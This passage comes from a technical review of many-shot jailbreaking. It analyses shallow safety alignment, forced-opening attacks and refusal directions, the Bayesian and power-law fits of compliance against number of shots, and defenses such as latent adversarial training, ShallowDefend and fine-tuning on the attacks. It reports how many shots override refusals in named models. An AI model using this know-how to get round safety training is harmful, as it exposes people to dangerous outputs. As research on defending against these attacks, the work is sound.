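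Anil and colleagues found that many-shot prompts changed models' answers to yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. A one-word answer has no later part for training to neglect, so the distinction between shallow and deep training cannot explain this change. They also found that the effect of additional shots follows a power law on harmless tasks, where there is no refusal to override. The effect appears to come from in-context learning in general, and shallow training may determine how much damage it can do.

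Researchers could check this by splitting the NLL of a harmful answer into two parts:

NLL(answer) = NLL(opening) + NLL(rest | opening)

If shallow training explains the vulnerability, the first term should contain most of the NLL that safety training adds and account for most of the fall in NLL as shots are added. The power law that Ackerman and Panickssery replicated describes the NLL of a whole response, so we can't tell from it where in the response the NLL falls.

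### Three meanings of "shallow"

Writers on safety training use "shallow" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Qi and colleagues measure the depth of alignment in tokens from the start of the response. A model's alignment is shallow in this sense if its safety training has little effect after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They acknowledge that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as how well it survives further training.

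Others use "shallow" to mean that training changes which behaviour a model prefers but leaves its knowledge intact. The superficial alignment hypothesis is one version of this view, and Arora and colleagues' finding that tuning changes priors more than knowledge is consistent with it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites work that likens fine-tuning to a wrapper around a stable set of abilities. The alignment of a model trained to recover from harmful openings could still be shallow in this sense, since the model may retain everything it needs to write the harmful answer.

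A third use of "shallow" refers to a small change in the model's internal representations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend on a single direction in the model's internal state, so removing that direction stops the model from refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) responds by training a model to refuse through several directions. In Llama 3 8B, all five directions it examined stayed active on harmful prompts under different jailbreaks, at roughly two to three times their level on harmless prompts. Such a model might still continue a forced opening if all five directions influence only the first words of the answer.

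The concentration of refusal training in the first tokens and the refusal direction in the model's representations may have a common cause, however. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the part of training that teaches the first token of a refusal. When many refusals open with the same words, their gradients concentrate in a few dimensions. Training on more varied openings spread the gradients out and made refusals harder to remove. This is a case study of one very small model, but it suggests that the uniform openings Qi and colleagues observed may themselves be a weakness.

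### Information about harm persists deep into an answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model's internal state can still show whether an answer is harmful after the model has begun to comply, which might not be expected if safety training affects only the opening. They inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at intervals through harmful and harmless answers, and recorded the model's internal state at those markers. A simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Readings from the last token the model had written were less reliable.

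With a forced opening of 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four sets. Inserting the markers partway through the answer, so that the model in effect began a new turn, raised the refusal rate to between 79% and 94%. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm raised it to at least 99.7%.

In these results, the information needed to refuse is present deep into an answer, but ordinary generation makes little use of it. A successful classifier doesn't show that the model relies on the same information. The change in behaviour is better evidence, but the shallow account would also predict it, because a new turn gives the model another chance to use its trained refusal opening.

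The implications for long prompts are less clear. In a many-shot prompt, the model's answer to the last request also begins just after these markers, and hundreds of harmful answers come before it. Chat models in 2024 often complied with such requests, so harmful text followed by a new turn is not always enough to produce a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt attack other than many-shot prompts.

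Two findings complicate the idea of a fixed depth. Kwon added the internal signal for harm back at different points after a forced opening. Adding it over the first half of a short stretch of the response restored refusals to 42%, as much as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it only at the first position gave 9%, and only over the second half gave 6%. The critical stretch is therefore early but longer than one token. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can turn the rest of the response harmful, even after many safe tokens. They conclude that the underlying problem is the model's tendency to continue whatever it has most recently begun. In support of this, Kwon found that blocking the early response's access to the forced words also reduced harmful continuations in a pretrained model with no safety training, from 64% to 25%.

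### Moving the decision in ShallowDefend

Most researchers treat shallowness as a defect, but Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it as a defense in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision, or in another version a safe reply, in the last turn of a conversation. The attacks spread a harmful request over several turns, and Ma and colleagues argue that they work by making a compliant opening seem natural before the harmful request arrives. The shallow-alignment account relies on the same step to explain how long prompts override refusal training.

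Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same instructions. To compare the models on identical text, they scored a response from the ordinary base model, which writes no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment would usually appear, peaked near where the decision would usually appear, and then faded. This looks like a shallow pattern that has moved to a more useful place, although the scored text contained no actual decision.

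Their interventions are more convincing. When they replaced the decision with "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies, much as a refusal opening had made Qi and colleagues' pretrained models safer. When they replaced it with "comply", the untrained models became unsafe, but the trained ones remained much safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision, but the added depth was limited. They also tested a forced refusal followed by the first tokens of a harmful answer. As the harmful text grew longer, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gradually lost its protection, and the trained version of Qwen3 8B did little better than the untrained one.

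For Llama, the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 60% to 90–93%, depending on the reward. On one test, the Llama models also refused 20–22% of harmless requests, up from 10%. Training on whole conversations may have changed how the model uses earlier turns, but the training dialogues had at most seven turns, far fewer than the number of examples in a typical many-shot prompt.

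### What deeper training should do to the many-shot curve

The account predicts that deeper training will protect a model against forced openings. That training should protect against long prompts only if it also changes how the model weighs the context.

Suppose that a harmful answer has an NLL of 12 nats, with 7 from the opening and 5 from the rest. If more shots reduce only the opening's NLL, the total approaches a floor of 5 nats. Recovery training that raises the NLL of the rest to 15 nats also raises the floor to 15, so the answer stays unlikely however long the prompt is. In the power law, this would be an increase in K, one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues considered lasting remedies.

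But a many-shot prompt contains whole harmful answers, not just their openings. Each one shows an assistant that starts to comply and keeps going, so more shots may also make the model less likely to switch to refusing partway through an answer. Deeper training would then increase the model's initial resistance without setting a minimum, and a longer prompt could make up the difference. To prevent this, the model would have to learn that a series of harmful answers in its context is no reason to give another.

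The evidence from other prompt attacks is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested models given Qi and colleagues' recovery training. Llama 2 became more robust to prompt attacks but also refused more harmless requests. Against Gemma 2, one attack that rewords the prompt succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. Even against forced openings, the training helped less as the opening got longer. After 500 tokens, five times the longest harmful start in Qi and colleagues' training examples, models with the training refused only about 40% of the time.

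Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to a direct test by testing both forced openings and many-shot prompts on the same retrained models. They retrained the models with either ordinary refusal training or a combined method that includes latent adversarial training. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm disturbs the model's internal states to make harmful answers more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

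| Training | Forced opening (%) | Many-shot prompt with optimised suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 48.8 | 16.5 |
| Further refusal training | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| Combined method with latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Protection against the two attacks improved together, but this does not show that depth in the response protects against long prompts. The latent method disturbs the model only at prompt positions, so it meets the prediction's condition by training the model to process the prompt differently. The many-shot prompts also included an optimised suffix. In addition, a single success rate cannot show whether training changed the curve's slope, its floor or only its starting level. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

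No published study appears to have tested the prediction itself. Testing it would require training one model to recover from harmful openings after short prompts and another to recover from them after long series of harmful examples, then measuring both parts of the NLL as the number of shots increases.

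## How well the equations fit measured behaviour

Of the accounts described so far, the Bayesian one gives the most direct formula for how compliance changes with the number of shots, and the persona account can use the same formula. Researchers have fitted it to measured curves and compared it with formulas that have little or no theory behind them.

### Four formulas for one curve

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas. Three predict the NLL of a response after n shots, and the Bayesian one predicts its probability.

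| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Power law | NLL = C n^(-a) + K |
| Bounded power law | NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-a) + K |
| Logistic | NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^a) + K |
| Bayesian | probability = w p₁ + (1 - w) p₂ |

C, a and K are the power law's starting level, exponent and floor, and n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the curve starts to fall steeply. The bounded and logistic formulas both give C + K with no shots and approach an ordinary power law as the number of shots grows. They differ only in whether the 1 is inside the power.

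In the Bayesian formula, w is the posterior probability of "comply", p₁ is the probability of the response under "comply", and p₂ is its probability under "refuse". As w rises from 0 to 1, the predicted probability of the response moves from p₂ to p₁.

### Why independent evidence gives a sigmoid

If every shot adds γ nats of evidence to prior log odds of b, then

w = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b + γn)))

This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid, and the NLL it produces does not follow a power law. When p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, for example, the NLL is -log w. While the log odds are far below zero, the NLL is almost exactly -(b + γn), so each shot lowers it by γ nats. Once the log odds are far above zero, the NLL is about exp(-(b + γn)), which shrinks faster than any power of n.

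The table compares the earlier Bayesian example (b = -13.8, γ = 0.5) with a power law that starts at the same value (C = 13.3, a = 0.5, K = 0).

| Shots | Independent evidence: NLL | Probability | Power law: NLL | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.0002% | 13.3 | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 11.8 | 0.0008% | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 90% | 2.4 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 0.00000001 | over 99.99% | 1.7 | 19% |

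With independent evidence, almost nothing seems to change for 16 shots, and then the model switches within about a dozen more. The power law has no such threshold, because every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL. On a log-log plot, the power law is a straight line, while the independent-evidence curve bends downwards more and more steeply until it reaches the floor set by p₁.

### Fits to artificial text

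Arora and colleagues first used text from five hidden Markov models, as Xie and colleagues had done. They trained small networks with 1 to 16 layers, and only those with three or more learned from examples in the prompt. They scored each formula by dividing the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed probabilities by the average observed probability. For example, if the root-mean-square difference is 0.025 and the average is 0.5, the error is 0.05.

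The table gives each formula's average error when the team fitted it to the first part of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The last column instead gives the error when they fitted and scored the formula on the whole curve.

| Formula | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.0347 | 0.0295 | 0.0279 |
| Power law | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0288 | 0.0274 |
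| Logistic | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.0354 | 0.0286 | 0.0268 |
| Bounded power law | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.0356 | 0.0287 | 0.0272 |

The Bayesian formula is the most accurate of the four when fitted to very little data, which is when a good theory should help most. But the power law is more accurate once the fit includes 10% of the curve. On whole curves, the Bayesian formula has the largest error, though the differences are tiny.

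The Bayesian model's advantage when fitted to the first 5% of each curve also depends on a simplification. A full Bayesian model of five sources needs a separate number for how probable each source makes the text of every other source, and has 31 parameters in all. Arora and colleagues cut this to 16 by making some of these numbers equal. The power law has 15 parameters, and the other two formulas have 20. The full model fits whole curves about as well as the logistic does, but when fitted to the first 5%, its error is 0.1820, the worst of all. The reduced model may therefore succeed as much because it has fewer parameters as because it uses Bayes' rule.

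Fine-tuning made the curves harder to describe. After supervised fine-tuning on one of the five sources, the average error on whole curves was about 0.07 for every formula. It was about 0.085 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In a variant of the experiment that gave every network the same number of training steps, direct preference optimisation produced curves that none of the formulas could describe. Developers use both methods to train chat models, so a good fit to a pretrained network does not guarantee a good fit to a chat model.

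### Fits to seven chat models

The same team then fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used two sets of reasoning questions, three yes-or-no questionnaires on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and test, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to 8,192 tokens. They discarded the last tenth of each curve because many models deteriorated near the end of the window.

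| Formula | All six tests | Three questionnaires | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | 0.054 | 0.62 |
| Power law | 0.1675 | 0.054 | 0.66 |
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| Bounded power law | 0.1637 | 0.050 | 0.64 |

Most differences in the overall averages were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula differed significantly only from the logistic, which had the lower error. The Bayesian formula's small lead over the power law comes from a single curve, for Gemma 7B on harmful requests. Without that curve, the two would have equal error, and the bounded power law would have lower error than both.

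Arora and colleagues conclude only that these models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. They are less cautious in rejecting the toy model in which one attention head averages a summary of each shot. They argue that it cannot be the real mechanism because it predicts a pure power law, whereas formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. The differences in fit are too small to support such a firm conclusion.

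The size of the error depends much more on the test than on the formula. Errors on harmful requests are more than ten times as large as on the questionnaires, whichever formula is used. For Gemma 2B, they exceed 1.2, which means the typical miss is larger than the average probability being predicted. The scoring method may explain part of these large errors, since dividing by a small average probability makes any miss look large.

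Even the HarmBench test measured only the probability of a short opening phrase, not of complete harmful answers. A language model without safety training wrote the example answers, all of which began with that phrase. A model could therefore raise the phrase's probability by copying words it had just seen dozens of times, without inferring anything about the assistant.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the number of shots

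Bigelow and colleagues kept the Bayesian sum of prior and evidence but changed how evidence accumulates, and they added the effect of steering:

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1 - α)

N is the number of shots and b is the prior log odds. The strength of the steering vector is m, and each unit of it adds a nats (this a is not the power law's exponent). The evidence from the shots is γN^(1 - α). When α is zero, every shot counts equally. When α is between 0 and 1, each additional shot counts for less. The sigmoid turns the log odds into a probability, and setting them to zero gives the number of shots at which the model crosses over:

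N* = [-(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1 - α))

The researchers fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on five questionnaires. Three covered the same traits as Arora and colleagues' questionnaires, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire contained 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer whether it would say each one. "Yes" indicated the trait for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would not appear to have the trait. The researchers tested prompts with up to 128 shots at 33 steering strengths, using 100 random prompts for each combination.

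The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation for crossover points was 0.97. The formula worked about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although Qwen's correlation for crossover points was lower, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the traits after only a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 on a harmless task with swapped labels for the mood of financial news, but only 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

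Four constants per questionnaire summarise hundreds of combinations of shots and steering, which is an achievement. But a correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach than it sounds, and it does not show that a rival formula would have done worse. In many of the combinations the model almost always or almost never shows the trait, and any S-shaped formula would be accurate there. Most of the steering strengths were also only 0.1 apart, so the formula usually had to predict values between close neighbours.

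The steering term also holds only up to a certain strength, which varied by questionnaire. Beyond that, the effect was no longer proportional to the steering strength, and the answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no". Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual answers, which Bigelow and colleagues compare to findings that groups of people can reason close to optimally even when individuals do not.

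Bigelow and colleagues' model has a Bayesian structure, but it takes the slowdown in the evidence from observation rather than from Bayes' rule. They start from the earlier finding that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each successive example falls as a power law, and add these terms up. If the term for the nth example is proportional to n^(-α), the total over N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1 - α). The model is slightly inconsistent, because if the NLL followed a power law, the probability could not follow a sigmoid exactly.

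The slowdown is still plausible, since later examples often resemble earlier ones. It also has the same mathematical form as the shrinking evidence in Wolf and colleagues' appendix.

### How much a stronger prior helps

Suppose b is -13.8, as before, γ is 1.5, α is 0.5, and there is no steering. The first shot adds 1.5 nats to the log odds, but the hundredth adds about 0.075. The log odds reach zero at (13.8/1.5)² = 84.6, so the model crosses over at about 85 shots. If training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, b falls to -20.7 and the crossover moves to about 191 shots. Another thousandfold cut moves it to about 339.

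With constant evidence, each thousandfold cut in the prior raised the crossover by 14 shots. Here the first cut raises it by 106 shots and the second by 148, so the same improvement in the prior gives more protection against long prompts. Steering has a similar effect. If one unit of steering is worth 3 nats, one unit towards the trait lowers the crossover from 85 shots to 52, and one unit away from it raises the crossover to 126.

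Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, adding one unit to log C multiplies the number of shots needed by 7.4. This seems to make stronger training even more valuable, but one unit of log C is a large step. It multiplies the NLL at one shot by 2.7, which would raise the 13.3 nats in the earlier example to 36, whereas a thousandfold cut in the prior odds adds only 6.9 nats.

If training doubles the starting resistance, C doubles in the power law (with K at zero) and -b doubles in the Bayesian formulas. The number of shots required then quadruples under the power law with an exponent of 0.5 and under sublinear evidence with α at 0.5, but only doubles under constant evidence. The power law and the sublinear formula can therefore predict the same benefit from further training even though they differ on whether the model switches suddenly.

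### From questionnaires to harmful requests

Answering yes or no about a personality trait is different from refusing a harmful request, and the answer helps nobody do harm. Models also give up their trained answers more easily on questionnaires. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models that Anil and colleagues tested on psychopathy do so. With that many shots, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to many of the forbidden requests.

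The NLL curves for the forbidden requests are a weak test of the formulas. The NLL of complete answers from Claude 2.0 falls from roughly 560 to 400 nats as the number of shots rises from 1 to 64. Over such a narrow range, many smooth curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes.

The success rates in the same paper cover a wider range and allow a rough test. The table shows predictions for 128 and 205 shots, based on the rates at 32 and 64 shots, from two formulas with two free constants each. The first is a power law for minus the logarithm of the success rate, with K set to zero. In the second, the log odds of success rise in proportion to the square root of the number of shots (α = 0.5). All figures are percentages.

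| Category | 128 shots: measured | Power law | Sublinear evidence | 205 shots: measured | Power law | Sublinear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 29 | 29 | 52 | 39 | 42 | 86 |
| Deception | 51 | 55 | 69 | 73 | 66 | 88 |
| Discrimination | 64 | 62 | 85 | 68 | 76 | 98 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 40 | 53 | 72 | 57 | 66 | 93 |

The power law is closer to the measured rates in all eight cases. Assuming constant evidence gives the worst fit, predicting at least 97% in every category at 205 shots. Moving α close to 1 makes the evidence fade faster and improves the sublinear predictions, but they remain too high everywhere. The measured percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each rate was probably calculated from 256 answers. The standard error would then be about three percentage points near 50%, so chance alone cannot explain gaps of 20 points or more.

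A success rate that rises slowly with the number of shots is compatible with the Bayesian account, because the rate pools many requests. If every request had a steep sigmoid curve, but the model switched to complying after 20 shots for some requests and 500 for others, the pooled rate would still rise slowly. A ceiling on compliance would also flatten the curve, for example if the model sometimes refused even when it had inferred a compliant assistant. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to repeat each request many times at each number of shots and plot a separate curve for each request.

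### The martingale test

The martingale test that Falck, Wang and Holmes used in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* does not involve fitting a curve. It checks an equality that must hold for a Bayesian learner when the order of the data carries no information:

P(next observation | data) = P(observation k steps later | data)

A learner cannot gain knowledge about the world by imagining more data, so its prediction should stay the same on average when it does.

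Suppose a Bayesian initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After seeing one head, they assign probability 2/3 to another. The second flip has a 2/3 chance of raising their next prediction to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance of lowering it to 1/2. The average, weighted by these chances, is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as the original prediction. This holds for any prior.

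The researchers gave language models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a series of observations and let them continue it many times. They checked whether the average prediction drifted and whether the relationship between earlier and later values in the continuations stayed constant, as it should. To see how much variation chance could explain, they ran the same procedure on a true Bayesian model.

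On coin flips, most models passed when they saw 50 flips and generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. When they generated 100 more, they failed more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5's predictions differed from the Bayesian ones in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Both did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, and the paper suggests instruction tuning may be the reason.

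A third check concerned uncertainty. As a Bayesian reasoner sees more flips, its estimates of the coin's bias should become less spread out at a known rate. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, which is sound for exact Bayesian inference. They also acknowledge that a language model could at best be approximately Bayesian, and that small departures accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Failures on long continuations are therefore weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference than failures on short ones,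 such as those with the bell curve.

Later papers disagree about whether language models behave in a Bayesian way. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues, whose title states that enough coin flips can make language models act Bayesian. Arora and colleagues themselves argue that exact Bayesian reasoning over all the training data may be beyond current models, but that these models could still behave in an approximately Bayesian way. Bigelow and colleagues' success in fitting average behaviour does not answer the objection based on the martingale test, because that test also averages over many continuations.

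However, the test has limited bearing on many-shot jailbreaking. It measures how a model's predictions change as the model adds its own observations, while in a many-shot prompt the attacker supplies all the examples. A model could drift when reading its own output and still respond to supplied examples much as the formula predicts. The models in the test were also continuing simple random sequences, with no refusal training to override.

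## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can learn more about what safety training does by measuring the curve before and after it and seeing which part moved. Fitting a formula to the finished model alone can't show this. Training might strengthen the prior against complying, which delays the switch to compliance. It might also remove some of the model's knowledge of the harmful behaviour, which raises the floor, or slow its in-context learning, which should lower the exponent.

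The exponent is an imperfect measure of speed. It describes proportional changes in the NLL, so a stronger prior alone can lower it slightly. Suppose that going from 4 to 16 shots lowers the NLL of a long harmful answer from 260 to 240 nats. With K at zero, the exponent is 0.058. If a stronger prior adds 50 nats at both points, the extra shots still remove 20 nats, but the exponent drops to 0.048.

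### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning. Both used general dialogues that encouraged helpful, harmless and honest responses. As training progressed, harmful responses to prompts without any shots became less likely, and the intercept rose. The exponent did not fall, so additional shots kept making harmful responses more likely. The floor K did not change significantly either.

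Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in its preferred wording, which raises the NLL of any text it would not have written itself. A higher intercept could therefore have little to do with harm. The team ran further experiments and ruled this out as the main reason for the rise, so the simplest interpretation is that ordinary training strengthened the prior and left the rest unchanged.

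### Training on the attack itself

Ordinary training data contains few prompts that look like a many-shot jailbreak, so Anil and colleagues also trained models on such prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired attacks of up to ten shots with harmless responses, then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed.

The same model behaved differently when the examples in the prompt were harmless. After enough fine-tuning, adding more of them barely made a harmless answer more likely. The Bayesian account predicts this, because further evidence has little effect on a hypothesis that is already nearly certain.

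The reinforcement learning experiment started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Many-shot prompts of up to ten shots replaced the prompts normally used to train harmlessness. Some of these attacks could still succeed at that stage, so the reward model had harmful responses to penalise. The intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same, even when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the training mix.

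The NLLs in these targeted experiments ranged from roughly 250 to 330 nats. On that scale, a stronger prior would change the exponent only slightly, as in the example of 260 and 310 nats, so the results are consistent with a change in the prior. They are weaker evidence about very long prompts, because the supervised test stopped at 30 shots and the prediction that a few hundred shots would still succeed extends the fitted line well beyond the data. Anil and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might work better.

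### Why a delay may be enough

When training raises the intercept but leaves the exponent unchanged, Anil and colleagues call the effect a temporary delay, because a longer prompt can still offset it. They add that a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window.

Their longest prompts used roughly 300 tokens per shot, so a window of 100,000 tokens would hold about 330 shots and a window of a million about 3,300. In the earlier example, a harmful answer with C = 8 and a = 0.5 reaches an NLL of 1 after 64 shots. To keep the NLL above 1 throughout the smaller window, training would have to raise C to about 18. The larger window would require a C of about 58, about seven times the original value.

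A developer who trained a model to meet the first target would have to train it again before offering the larger window. An attacker can also combine many-shot prompting with another jailbreak that lowers the intercept. In this example, lowering C by a third cuts the number of shots needed by 56%. For this reason, Anil and colleagues doubt that a fix can last if it leaves the exponent unchanged. A shorter context window would also limit the attack, but it would make the model less useful.

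### Prior and knowledge in artificial text

A model's knowledge of a behaviour is hard to measure in natural language because nobody knows the true probabilities. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by returning to the small networks they had pretrained on text from five hidden Markov models. They fine-tuned each network on text from only one source, which stood for approved behaviour. They then put examples from the other sources in the prompt to see whether these would bring the suppressed behaviour back.

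The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pretraining data. The team fitted the Bayesian formula separately for each amount. Light fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards the approved source but barely changed how well the network modelled the others. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the network gave to text from a suppressed source, even when the prompt had made the source clear. Because the network now modelled that source less well, more examples in the prompt could not fully restore the behaviour.

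Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed. Once the amount of data passed a threshold, nearly all the weight abruptly moved to the approved source. Arora and colleagues are less clear about how size affects knowledge. They write that knowledge began to change after about the same amount of data in every network, but also that suppression was slower in larger networks.

The same amount of safety training may therefore change a larger model's prior less. This may be another reason why larger models can need fewer shots, besides the faster in-context learning that Anil and colleagues measured. However, the largest network in the experiment had only 114 million parameters.

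Heavy fine-tuning was also harmless in this setting because the team had no use for the other four sources. A chat model fine-tuned only on refusals for as long as it was pretrained would presumably lose most of its useful knowledge too.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs in which text from the approved source was preferred to text from another source. DPO tries to increase the quantity

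log [P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] - log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)]

where P₀ is the probability before this training. Suppose that both texts start with a probability of 0.1. If the preferred text falls to 0.05 and the rejected text to 0.001, the quantity rises from 0 to 3.9. The objective has improved even though the approved text is now half as likely.

In the experiment, DPO lowered the networks' probabilities for text from all five sources, including the approved one, and changed more of their knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did. The estimates are less reliable after heavy DPO because the Bayesian formula then fits the curves worse.

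### Llama before and after instruction tuning

To test whether the pattern holds in a real model, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, the pretrained model, with the Instruct version, which Meta fine-tuned for chat. They fitted the formula to both on the same six tests they had used for the seven chat models.

Instruct had a lower prior for the harmful behaviours than Base. But as the number of shots grew, the posterior probability of those behaviours approached its maximum in both models. The team concludes that instruction tuning changed the prior without removing knowledge of those behaviours. They suggest this may be because developers use too little computation for fine-tuning compared with pretraining.

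Part of this conclusion follows from the formula, in which enough shots outweigh any prior above zero. The useful finding is that enough shots to do this fit within the context window. The evidence is weaker for harmful requests than for the questionnaires, because the formula fitted instruction-tuned models poorly on harmful requests.

Instruction tuning may also have changed the speed of learning. Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base on every test except the harmful requests, although Base's performance deteriorated in long prompts. The exception for harmful requests could mean that safety training slowed the learning of harmful behaviour in particular, but one pair of models is not enough to establish this.

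### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned all its layers on about 4,000 examples. Some of these were many-shot attacks in which the assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, but then replied appropriately to the last message. The attacks had 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults. The training loss covered only the final reply, so the model learned to recover after a long series of bad answers. Qi and colleagues instead trained models to recover from a harmful opening within a single answer.

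Half of the attacks used the standard markers for the user and assistant roles. The other half placed the whole series inside one user message, with invented labels. An attacker would have to use such labels if the company running the model removed the real markers from users' text. The training data also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's normal abilities.

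The table shows the slope for prompts with up to 48 shots. Each figure appears to be the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token when the number of shots doubles. A negative slope means more shots make harmful answers more likely.

| Test | Original model, invented labels | Fine-tuned model, invented labels | Fine-tuned model, standard markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | -0.022 | -0.013 | -0.011 |
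| Harmful questions, second source | -0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third source | -0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults, same source as training | -0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

With standard markers, fine-tuning made the slope significantly flatter on all four tests. It also almost eliminated inappropriate replies to the longest attacks, as judged by two other language models.

Slower in-context learning could flatten a slope to zero but not make it positive. Where the slope is positive, a longer series of harmful answers makes another one less likely, so the series seems to act as a cue to refuse. This resembles the third hypothesis in the Bayesian account, in which an assistant complies many times and then refuses. Every attack in the training data had at least eight shots and ended in an appropriate reply, so longer prompts may have looked more like the ones on which the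 model had learned to reply appropriately after a series of harmful answers.

The fine-tuning did not appear to harm other in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with sequences of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching sequence of the words "even" and "odd". The model had to work out the rule from up to 64 examples without instructions, and it did so as well after fine-tuning as before. This is encouraging, but the training puzzles were also about sequences, so a less similar task would have been a stronger test.

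The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a test of multi-turn conversation did not drop. In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies when they saw the two models' replies side by side, but rated them equally appropriate when they saw them separately.

The team also tried to help the model distinguish who had written each part of the prompt, because a model that could detect that it had not written the earlier answers might resist many-shot prompts. They added vectors to its internal state that represented the user, the assistant or the model's own writing. The vectors either had too little effect on attacks or also disrupted normal in-context learning. Fine-tuning the model with the vectors in place was no better than fine-tuning alone.

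### Whether the two results conflict

Ackerman and Panickssery's result contradicts the general claim that fine-tuning can raise only the intercept. The 2024 measurements could still be correct, because the experiments used different models, data and attack lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested the supervised version on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as nearly all of those in their tests. Both results could hold if a model learns to resist only series of similar length to those in its training.

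Attack length probably isn't the whole explanation. Anil and colleagues fitted their exponent partly to prompts short enough to appear in the training data, and the slope stayed steep there too. The invented labels, the mix of ordinary conversations or the choice of model could also matter, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

In the newer experiment, training also delayed jailbreaks on harmful questions from the training source. The slope flattened but remained negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin to work at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the experiment's 8,192-token window, so the model was safe within that window, but many current models have far longer ones.

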